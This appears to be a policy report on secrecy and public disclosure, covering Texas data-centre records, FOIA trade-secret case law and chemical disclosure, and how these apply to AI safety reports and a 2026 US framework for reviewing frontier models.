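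A facility's county reveals more about its identity when the county has few data centres. Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that the survey eventually drew 155 responses, about two-thirds of them from facilities already in operation. Nearly 60% of those operating facilities were in five counties, an average of about a dozen in each. An attacker who knew only that a facility was in Dallas County would still have to work out which one it was. In a rural county with a single data centre, the county alone would identify the facility, and the attacker could then link the cooling system and water source to a known building.

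The commission could deal with the rural cases without hiding every location. It could publish the county with each facility's water and electricity use, and release the cooling and connection details separately with no location. Residents would learn what they most want to know, and nobody could link a technical weakness to a site. The commission has instead chosen to withhold locations, which people nearby need to make use of the other figures.

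Many locations are already public. Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they’re going*, identified at least 248 planned projects. A determined attacker could repeat the journalists' work, so the secrecy mostly affects people who don't have time to do that, some of whom learn about a project very late. The Texas Tribune reports that developers can use non-disclosure agreements and shell companies to hide the details of their deals. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, attributes much of the public anger about data centres to the lack of information on their effects.

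Of the three cases, the commission has the best claim to be acting out of caution. It has described how the danger would arise and asked to withhold only two of the survey's fields, and it has no obvious failure of its own to conceal. But it has not publicly identified an attack that depends on knowing the county, and its argument is much the same as one the attorney general's office rejected in 2025. An agency that cites terrorism whenever someone requests this type of record may no longer be checking whether the danger is real. Joseph Larsen, a Houston lawyer, told Straight Arrow News that governmental bodies often use such arguments because "the burden of proof is low".

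### What electricity and location reveal about AI computing

The commission's case is about the grid, but the same records would also interest anyone trying to work out an AI developer's computing power. A data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling use about the same amount, each chip accounts for 1,400 watts, and a 100-megawatt site could run roughly 71,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 41 days.

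The result is only a rough upper limit. Newer chips do more work per watt, and an annual electricity total does not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, though frequent meter readings might. Water use gives an even rougher estimate because it depends on the weather and the type of cooling. A cryptocurrency mine's electricity use is irrelevant to AI if its machines can only mine.

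Knowing a site's location lets people link an anonymous figure to a company. Someone who knows the county can use land records, building permits, and satellite images to find out who owns the site and who rents it. A rival could then estimate the developer's capacity. Expected peak demand is more sensitive than current use because it could reveal how fast the developer plans to grow.

An AI regulator could obtain the same facts in confidence and use them to look for a large site that a developer had not declared. Independent researchers could not do this without public records.

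### Water records in San Antonio and The Dalles

Utilities can withhold the same kind of figure without citing terrorism. The television station KSAT asked San Antonio's water utility for three years of records on 36 data centres. KSAT's *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records* (2026) reports that the utility cited a state law on smart-meter data and refused to release anything recorded since it began installing the meters, around 2023.

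Diego Bernal, the legislator who wrote that law, said he had meant to keep payday lenders from seeing families' water use. Asked whether the utility was applying it as he intended, he answered, "Absolutely not." The utility replied that it was following a February 2026 ruling in which the attorney general's office applied the law to commercial accounts. Because the two requests fell under different statutes, the same office that wanted the commission's survey released had kept the meter readings from the public.

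The San Antonio utility withheld the figures without anyone having to argue that they were dangerous or valuable, and it had little choice once the attorney general had ruled. A rule written for households now covers some of the largest water users in the region, and will continue to do so until the legislature or the attorney general changes it.

In 2021 The Oregonian asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, how much water Google's data centres used there. The city refused to disclose the figure, claiming it was Google's trade secret, and when the local district attorney ordered it to release the records, it sued the newspaper. The city dropped the case in December 2022. The records showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city.

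A yearly total for water use combines the effects of the site's size, its cooling design and the weather, so a competitor could learn little from it about how Google runs its computers. Google began publishing water figures for its individual American sites at about the time the case ended, which it probably would not have done if the totals had been worth much to rivals. Residents had a stronger interest in the number because they shared a limited water supply with the company, which was planning to expand.

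### Asking the companies for permission

While the Texas commission was in court over two survey answers, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was trying to publish more information. In August Governor Greg Abbott had halted new data-centre connections until the commission and ERCOT completed an audit of the projects. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT then asked developers for permission to disclose their answers on water use, electricity demand and noise. By 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had agreed, according to Foxhall's *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (2026).

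Some of the other projects may simply not have replied yet. But a developer gains little by agreeing early, since its figures would attract attention while its competitors' stayed hidden. A developer asked for permission also does not have to explain what harm publication would do, so silence prevents publication as effectively as a well-founded claim of secrecy.

Texas had already made grid connection conditional on answering the audit, so it could have told developers from the start that it would publish their answers on water, electricity and noise. Companies that objected could then have requested an exception and explained why. ERCOT instead asked for consent to publish after the companies had answered, when it had much less leverage.

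## Trade-secret exemptions in US information law and chemical disclosure

A data-centre developer in Texas could keep its water and electricity figures private by not answering the grid operator. A company that wants a federal agency to withhold its records needs them to fall under one of FOIA's exemptions, usually Exemption 4 for business information. Since 2019, companies have had to prove much less for that exemption to apply.

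The exemption covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential" and that an agency obtained "from a person", which includes a company. Courts read "trade secret" narrowly here. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since 1983 required a direct link between the secret and the making of a product. In 2001 that court held that an airbag's performance is not a trade secret. For the same reason, a model's test scores probably would not qualify. A company has a better chance with the broader category, confidential commercial information. Most disputes over that category have been about the word "confidential", which Congress never defined.

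### From competitive harm to a company's own habits

In 1974 the D.C. Circuit set the test for confidentiality that most courts came to use. A conservation group had asked for the financial records of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The court held in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* that information was confidential if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. For the next 45 years, most disputes were about whether release would cause competitive harm.

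This test sometimes favoured companies over the public. The aircraft maker Sikorsky and the engine maker Pratt and Whitney sued to stop the Defense Department from releasing its evaluations of their quality control. Henderson (2010), in *United Technologies Corp. v. United States Department of Defense*, agreed with the companies that the department had misapplied Exemption 4. An official judgement that a factory's checks were poor could therefore stay secret even under a test based on harm.

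The D.C. Circuit narrowed the test in 1992, in a dispute over nuclear safety reports. The Institute for Nuclear Power Operations, an industry non-profit, had written the reports and given them voluntarily to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked to see them. The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to give the government. For information they volunteered, it asked only whether the supplier would customarily keep it from the public. The public had a weaker claim to the safety reports because no law had required the industry to hand them over.

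The US Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in 2019, in a case that began with a request from the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper. The paper was investigating possible fraud in the food-stamp programme and asked the Agriculture Department how much the programme had paid each store each year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but not the amounts. After a trial, a judge found that publishing the amounts could do some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them. The department accepted the ruling, but the Food Marketing Institute, which represents grocers, took over the case and appealed.

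Writing for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Gorsuch (2019) found nothing about competitive harm in the text of the exemption and accused the 1974 court of a "casual disregard of the rules of statutory interpretation". When Congress passed FOIA in 1966, "confidential" meant private or secret. Information is therefore confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner must keep the information private, but the Court did not decide whether the assurance is also required, because the grocers had one.

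Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that requiring "substantial" competitive harm was too strict, but wanted proof of some genuine harm to the owner's business. Otherwise, he feared, agencies would withhold information "for reasons no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". In *Supreme Court Remands and Reverses Decision Against Food Marketing Institute*, the grocers' association FMI welcomed the ruling for preventing disclosures that would put businesses "at competitive disadvantages". But the new test does not require a company to show any such disadvantage. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, criticises the new test for deferring too much to companies' own habits of secrecy, and notes that a Senate bill to restore the old one failed.

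An agency can still limit the exemption by telling companies beforehand that it will make their information public. According to the Department of Justice's guide, several courts have held that a company then loses its claim to confidentiality. In 2020 a court applied this to injury records from Amazon warehouses, because the Labor Department had indicated that it would disclose them. A regulator that wants the public to see safety reports should therefore say so before the first one arrives. The same advice follows from Monsanto's case, in which the company's right to compensation depended on what the government had promised.

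### The return of harm in 2016

Congress had added a separate requirement three years before the Supreme Court ruled, in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. An agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The rule covers requests made after 30 June 2016, and the newspaper's request was older, so the Court did not mention the rule.

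The effect of the rule depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects, and two federal trial courts disagreed about this in 2019. A court in northern California said that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Disclosure always destroys confidentiality, so the rule adds nothing on this reading. A court in Washington, D.C., said that the exemption protects the supplier's economic or business interests, which brings back a version of the question that the Supreme Court had removed.

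The Second Circuit, which covers New York, was the first appeals court to choose between them. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records on Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. Its maker, Sarepta, had tested it on twelve patients in the two studies at issue. FDA reviewers unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies, but a senior official overruled them. The FDA released more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports.

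Chin (2022), in *Seife v. FDA*, held that the exemption protects the supplier's commercial or financial interests, and that to withhold a record an agency must show foreseeable harm to those interests. He reasoned that Congress passed the 2016 rule because agencies were withholding records whose release would do no harm. If the loss of confidentiality were itself enough harm, the rule would change nothing. The argument is convincing, and Varadarajan calls Chin's reading the "far more sensible" one.

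Seife still lost. Sarepta explained how competitors could use the redacted details to design their own studies, and one of Seife's own experts had conceded that some results had a "small incremental value to competitors". Because the harm no longer has to be substantial, even that concession helps the company. Seife also argued that doctors and patients needed the information, but Chin replied that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health. A requester who wants to read an AI company's biological-weapons tests would get the same answer.

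A ruling from August 2026 shows how easily a company can meet the requirement. Tyson Foods had asked the Agriculture Department to approve a "climate friendly" label for a brand of beef, and an environmental group wanted to see how Tyson had calculated the claimed 10% cut in greenhouse gases. In *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the department withhold the method and a table of emission sources. The evidence of harm came from Tyson's own executives, who said competitors could copy the programme without paying to develop it.

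By then Tyson had settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing not to make such climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them. The judge thought the settlement made no difference, since Tyson might still use the work later. The group had read the full documents during that lawsuit, but a court order barred it from keeping them.

The judge also treated Tyson's submission as voluntary and applied the 1992 rule, although Tyson had filed the documents to get its label approved. By that reasoning, a submission could count as voluntary whenever a company makes it to obtain something optional. Test results that an AI developer submitted to earn an official safety label might also count as voluntary.

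Another weakness of the 2016 rule is that an agency need not show harm if another law prohibits disclosure. An agency can argue that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law, a question Chin did not have to decide. If courts accept the argument, agencies could avoid the question of harm in many Exemption 4 cases.

The rule is more useful against blanket refusals. The Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025) summarises a D.C. Circuit decision requiring a court's record to confirm that the agency could not have separated and released more material without foreseeable harm. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* describes a case in which a judge let the Defense Department group similar records, but only if it explained the harm for each group. Both cases involved Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations. The 2016 rule also applies to Exemption 4, so an agency should not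 be able to withhold a whole safety report because one page is sensitive.

### What counts as commercial

Since almost any private record can now count as confidential, requesters have turned to disputing whether the records are "commercial". In the leading case, a watchdog group asked who was supplying the drug pentobarbital after the federal government announced in 2019 that it would use it to resume executions. The Bureau of Prisons withheld the names, arguing that the suppliers could lose business if their names became public.

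Writing for the D.C. Circuit, Pillard (2023) held that a risk of bad publicity does not make information commercial. The information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it concerns the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Otherwise a company and an agency could hide almost anything embarrassing by agreeing to keep it secret. Varadarajan sees this requirement as one of the most promising ways to narrow the exemption.

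But the government won when the case returned to the trial court, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar 31 2024* (2024). The judge found that the names were commercial after all, because they would reveal that the companies had sold something to the government.

A requester had more success in the Ninth Circuit. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation, asked the Labor Department for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, race and sex. The department released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 that did. Allied Universal, which supplies security guards, argued that rivals could work out its capacity from the number of guards. Johnstone (2025), in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, replied that the figures did not reveal wages,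 schedules or overheads, and that their connection with Allied's sales was too indirect. The court ordered the department to release the reports.

The decision also shows the limits of this approach. Johnstone lists "documentation of the health and safety experience" of products among what courts treat as commercial. An AI company probably could not withhold the size of its safety team as commercial information, but it could argue that test results are commercial because they describe the product it sells.

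### One AI safety report under each test

Suppose a developer gives a federal agency a safety report that contains a new method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the model's bad score, and a count of the company's safety staff by job. The developer has kept all of this private, and none of it would help an attacker. A journalist requests the report. The table shows the likely result if only Exemption 4 is in dispute. "Withheld" means the agency may refuse to release the information, although it can usually choose to release it.

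| Legal test | Test method | Bad score | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, for a report the law requires | Withheld if copying it would give rivals a substantial advantage | Released unless rivals could learn a great deal from it | Released |
| 1992, for a voluntary report | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| 2019, without the harm rule | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| 2019, with harm to business interests | Withheld if rivals could use it | Disputed | Probably released |
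| 2019, with confidentiality as the protected interest | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| 2025, Ninth Circuit's reading of "commercial" | Still commercial | Still commercial | Released |

The score is the hardest case under the current law. The developer would argue that a rival could learn from it which safeguard is weak, and after the Sarepta decision a small advantage may be enough. Its claim would be much weaker if it could point only to customers who might leave. Pillard wrote that Exemption 4 does not protect against some commercial harms, including harm from public scrutiny. But lost sales are also a financial harm in the ordinary sense, and the judge in Tyson's case declined to decide whether damage to a reputation counts. Courts should hold that it does not, because otherwise a developer would have a stronger claim to secrecy when its model performed worse.

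The test method could also qualify as a trade secret if the developer uses it to make the model. Tyson's accounting method qualified because Tyson used it to produce the beef, not just to assess it afterwards. A developer that runs a safety test during training, and changes the model in response, could argue that the test is part of making the product. A test run only on the finished model would look more like the airbag data.

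The result may be different if the government tests the model itself, because Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government. In 1969 a court held that the exemption didn't cover the Veterans Administration's own tests of hearing aids, since only the hearing aids had come from the manufacturers. If an agency wrote its own questions and ran them on a developer's model, the exemption might not cover those results either. But it covers government documents that repeat or reveal a company's information. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit applied it to aviation officials' comments on Boeing's 737 MAX, which had returned to service after two fatal crashes. Agency staff should therefore record their own findings separately from what the developer told them.

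### Counting secrets in fracking fluids

Lawsuits show how judges treat the few secrecy claims that somebody challenges, but not how often companies make them. Researchers can study that using FracFocus, a public registry launched in 2011 where oil and gas companies list the chemicals they use in fracking, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil or gas. A company can leave out an ingredient's identity if it marks the entry as a trade secret or confidential, so every claim is visible in the registry.

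Two government bodies and a peer-reviewed study have counted these entries.

| Analysis | Sample | Disclosures with at least one secret | Ingredient entries withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (2015) | More than 39,000 disclosures, January 2011 to February 2013 | More than 70% | 11% |
| Energy Department advisory task force (2014) | Wells registered from June 2013 | About 84% | Not compared here |
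| Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in the journal *Energy Policy* | 96,449 disclosures, March 2011 to April 2015 | Not compared here | 16.5% |

An activist's claim that most wells have a secret ingredient and a company's claim that it discloses most ingredients can both be true, because each fluid has many ingredients. If a company's fluids each have 14 ingredients and it independently hides each ingredient 11% of the time, about 80% of the fluids will contain at least one secret. The share of incomplete lists matters more to a neighbour who wants to know what to test a water well for, while the share of ingredients withheld is more useful for judging how freely companies claim secrecy.

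Neither figure measures how many claims were false. There is also good evidence that the information has commercial value and that companies had reason to fear imitation. In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018) studied shale gas wells in Pennsylvania, where they could see which chemicals companies had used before the information became public. After disclosure, companies' choices became more alike, which is consistent with copying. Companies that copied carefully got more productive wells, but the most productive companies innovated less.

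However, how much companies withheld depended heavily on how they reported their ingredients. They usually listed each commercial product with the chemicals in it, which could help a rival reproduce the product. Some instead gave one list of products and a separate list of all the chemicals in the well. Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies using separate lists withheld up to four times less. Many of the secrets were therefore about which product contained which chemical, rather than which chemicals went underground. Neighbours have good reason to ask what went underground, but they seldom need to know which product it came from.

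AI developers could similarly list all the dangerous abilities they tested for and all the safeguards they used, without saying which safeguard dealt with which ability. Readers could not judge whether a particular safeguard suited its purpose, but they would still learn whether the developer had overlooked a danger entirely.

### Who has to justify the secret in Wyoming

In 2010 Wyoming began requiring companies to tell its Oil and Gas Conservation Commission what was in their fracking fluids, but the commission could keep trade secrets from the public. Environmental groups, including the Powder River Basin Resource Council, asked the commission to disclose ingredients it had agreed to protect. The commission refused, and a trial judge upheld the refusal after asking, in effect, only whether the commission had acted reasonably.

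In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (March 2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court. It held that the state's public-records law required the trial judge to decide independently whether the ingredients were trade secrets, and that the official withholding them had to justify the secrecy. The court adopted the narrow definition of a trade secret that the D.C. Circuit had used for FOIA since 1983, but did not decide whether the ingredients met it.

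The parties settled in 2015, so no court ruled on any ingredient. As part of the settlement, the commission agreed to ask companies for more detailed reasons. But the decision did address a practical problem with challenging a secret. A requester who does not know what a chemical is can hardly prove that competitors already know about it, while the company that chose the chemical can easily explain how it has kept that choice secret.

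Federal agencies disclosed less. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, reports that the EPA and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, refused to publicly identify the fracking chemicals they knew about. In 2015 the bureau issued a rule promising disclosure, but industry groups challenged it, and the Trump administration rescinded it before the bureau had released any formulas.

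### Chemical secrets before and after 2016

Since the 1970s, the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, has required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. Companies could mark information as confidential, usually without explaining why, and these claims did not expire. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of these notices contained some information marked as confidential.

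The EPA could challenge a claim but needed staff to do so. The auditors reported that it challenged about 14 submissions a year, and that companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. These withdrawals are stronger evidence of overclaiming than the 95% figure, because a company with a good reason for secrecy would often defend its claim. But the EPA presumably challenged the claims that looked weakest, so the rest may have been stronger. Some companies may also have withdrawn valid claims because defending them would have cost more than the secrets were worth.

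The law generally did not let companies keep health and safety studies secret, but they could often conceal the name of the chemical studied. The public could then read that a substance had harmed laboratory animals without learning which substance it was. In 2011 the EPA released the names of more than 150 chemicals in such studies. The UK AI institute's early test results were similarly hard to use because they did not name the models tested.

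Congress rewrote the rules in June 2016 in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a claim | Usually only if the EPA asked | Required with the claim, with listed exceptions |
| Review by the EPA | At its discretion | All claims to hide the identity of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims that need reasons |
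| Deadline for review | None | Generally 90 days |
| Duration | No fixed end | Ten years for most claims, renewable with fresh reasons |

The exceptions cover some information that Congress thought was usually sensitive, such as details of a manufacturing process, customers' names and exact production volumes. A company need not give reasons at the outset for keeping this information secret, and its claims to secrecy do not expire after ten years. The EPA can therefore spend its time on claims that are more likely to be doubtful.

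For chemicals already on the market, the EPA initially did not ask companies whether a competitor could identify the chemical by analysing a product. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the law required the agency to ask this. Secrecy gives a chemical's maker little protection if anyone can buy a product and identify the chemical in a laboratory. A regulator could similarly ask AI companies whether outsiders could discover a withheld fact by using the model.

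The EPA's list of chemicals allows a rough comparison over time. Around 2010, about 17,000 of some 83,000 listed chemicals, or roughly 20%, had secret identities. The reform required the agency to find out which chemicals were still in use, and required companies to renew their claims to keep those chemicals' identities secret. In February 2019, the EPA reported 40,655 chemicals in use, of which 7,757, or 19%, had secret identities.

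The EPA had not yet reviewed the renewed claims, and the later figure leaves out thousands of chemicals that nobody had reported using, so the comparison does not show that the reform failed. It does suggest that a duty to renew claims may not discourage many companies if they can do it cheaply, so official review is still needed to weed out unjustified claims.

In 2021 the EPA announced that it expected to make another 390 chemical identities public. At least one manufacturer had reported each of these identities without claiming that it was confidential, but the official list still treated it as secret. The EPA could find these cases by comparing its own records, without proving that any company had lied, and it could have done so years earlier.

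Outcomes of individual reviews also need careful interpretation. An approval means that a company met the legal standard, not that secrecy was in the public interest. A denial may mean that the information was no longer secret or that the company filled in the form badly. A company may withdraw a claim because it accepts that the claim is invalid or because defending it isn't worth the expense. To estimate how many claims are invalid, a regulator would have to review a random sample, not just the claims that look suspicious. This is why the reform's requirement to review a representative quarter of most other claims is valuable.

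The first claims made under the new law reached the ten-year limit in June 2026. Even if every renewal were handled perfectly, ten years would be too long for AI. A chemical may stay on the market for decades, but most details of a 2026 model will be of little use to competitors long before 2036.

### How much agencies could already share

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold information but does not require it to. Morten argues that agencies have become more secretive than the law requires. In his view, most major federal regulators are allowed to publish at least some genuine trade secrets, because Congress gave them broad power over the information they hold. Other laws can make publication expensive or require agencies to prepare for it, but do not generally forbid it. Many officials believe otherwise, and even the Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that federal laws "generally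 prohibit" agencies from disclosing such information.

The Federal Trade Commission is among the exceptions. An AI regulator's freedom would depend on the law that created it, so Congress would need to address the question.

Morten's examples show what publication can achieve. In 1941 the FDA found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. It told the press that Winthrop had placed machines for two different drugs next to each other, a detail of a manufacturing process the company had tried to keep secret. Winthrop changed its methods, and the FDA tightened its rules for the whole industry. In 2016 another agency published an inspection report on the blood-testing company Theranos that described flaws in its secret device. Outside experts judged the device too unreliable for a laboratory service, and Theranos soon withdrew or corrected tens of thousands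 of results.

Both companies had dangerous products, so these cases do not show that publishing secrets is usually worthwhile. Morten recommends bounded "gardens" of information rather than full publication. A regulator would admit some people, such as academic researchers, and keep competitors out. Those admitted would accept limits on what they could do with the information. FOIA does not allow such selective release, so regulators would have to set up separate programmes.

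For AI, a garden could let university researchers read full safety reports and publish their conclusions but not the test methods. Deciding who is a competitor would be difficult, because many AI researchers move between universities and companies, and some work for both. A pharmacologist who reads a drug study has less opportunity than an AI researcher to use what they read in a rival's product soon afterwards.

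Industry's main objection is that companies will share less if they cannot rely on secrecy. Agencies make the same argument. In early 2020, the FDA would not name a drug that was in short supply because of the coronavirus. A spokesperson said the agency depended on companies' cooperation and that, without trust, they would be "less willing to provide this voluntary information". The Supreme Court accepted in the food-stamp case that assurances of privacy may encourage companies to give the government information "vital to its work".

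Morten replies that most regulators do not have to depend on goodwill. Some can keep a product off the market until they have the data, and most can demand documents or send inspectors. In 2021 the road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and said it would publish most of the data. By November 2022 it had disclosed data on 18 fatal accidents. After the 2016 reform, chemical companies still had to notify the EPA if they wanted to make new chemicals.

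This is a good but incomplete answer where the law compels disclosure. A regulator can demand a report, but it cannot easily make a company investigate a problem it would rather not write about. Fear of publication might lead staff to keep fewer notes or run fewer tests. Inspectors and rules on what to test can reduce this risk, but they require money and experts.

The objection is much stronger where testing is voluntary, as it officially is under the US government's agreements with AI developers, because a company can stop taking part. The 1992 nuclear decision protected voluntary reports for much the same reason. But a government can also keep information coming by legally requiring companies to supply it. If it relies on voluntary reports because it has not passed such a law, the companies' reluctance is as much a reason to pass one as to promise them secrecy.

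## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

In 2026 the US government set up a scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. It kept secret both the companies' information and its own rules, such as which models it reviews, who reviews them and how they decide. The presidential order behind the scheme is public, but the document that explains how it works is not. Companies may share less with a regulator that could publish their secrets, but that concern does not apply to the regulator's own rules.

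### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and it appeared three days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified testing process and a voluntary framework.

The testing process measures how good AI models are at tasks such as breaking into computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". This threshold is secret, unlike the published compute thresholds in Californian and European law, so a developer cannot work out alone whether its model qualifies.

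Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive it before the public. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

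The order requires confidentiality and intellectual-property protection for the models that developers hand over. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says these terms will be critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further. The order also classifies the testing process, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it.

The relevant part of the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one through this order, because it does not invoke a statute that would support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

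### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive on two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the directive made both models unavailable to everyone. The bureau relied on export-control powers it had never used to control access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the framework.

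Export law was poorly suited to this. It can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but as the Harvard Law Review explains, a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The bureau could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that was to create the category for model weights.

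Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. The government soon let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or giving its criteria. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

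OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, two weeks after the directive. At the government's request, it limited them to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The company said that government vetting of who gets access should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the limit "bad news". The wider launch followed on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

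### The decision not to publish

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. An unnamed White House official confirmed this two days later but would not describe the framework, saying that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Accounts differ on how many smaller companies took part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a variety of smaller companies attended, while *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source firms. Both could be true, since a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t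 happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the discussion reached the framework.

The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log everyone who uses them, and the company's own employees have limited access. The public cannot confirm this last point, but if it is right, the framework has the strength of covering models in internal use, which many disclosure rules miss.

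The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the framework is still changing. It may later cover open models, for example. But changes are harder for outsiders to track if they have never seen the framework. Developers also revise their safety frameworks, yet California requires large developers to publish theirs.

The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary deal. In September it announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* names the six companies that signed. On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the commitment's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's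 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names and the legal authority for the scheme, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the agencies to release any parts of the records they could separate from exempt material, and to list and justify whatever they withheld.

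The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy appealed, then sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order a response by 30 September, when the legal protections that companies rely on when sharing information with GOLD EAGLE were due to expire unless Congress extended them. Protect Democracy also argued that each new model would pass through the secret review before outsiders could examine the rules.

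The two sides reported an agreement to the court in a joint filing on 15 September. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework itself, the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI, goes through the government's letter and its index of the records.

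| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal deliberations) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (business information) |

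The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, but its dates show that officials were approving partners by 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the framework existed. They were still approving partners in mid-September. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### How well the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 covers only records that officials have properly classified. In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the framework since then. The 2009 order on classified information allows this even after a FOIA request, if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. Judges seldom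 overrule an agency on what would endanger the country, but they check whether it followed the classification rules.

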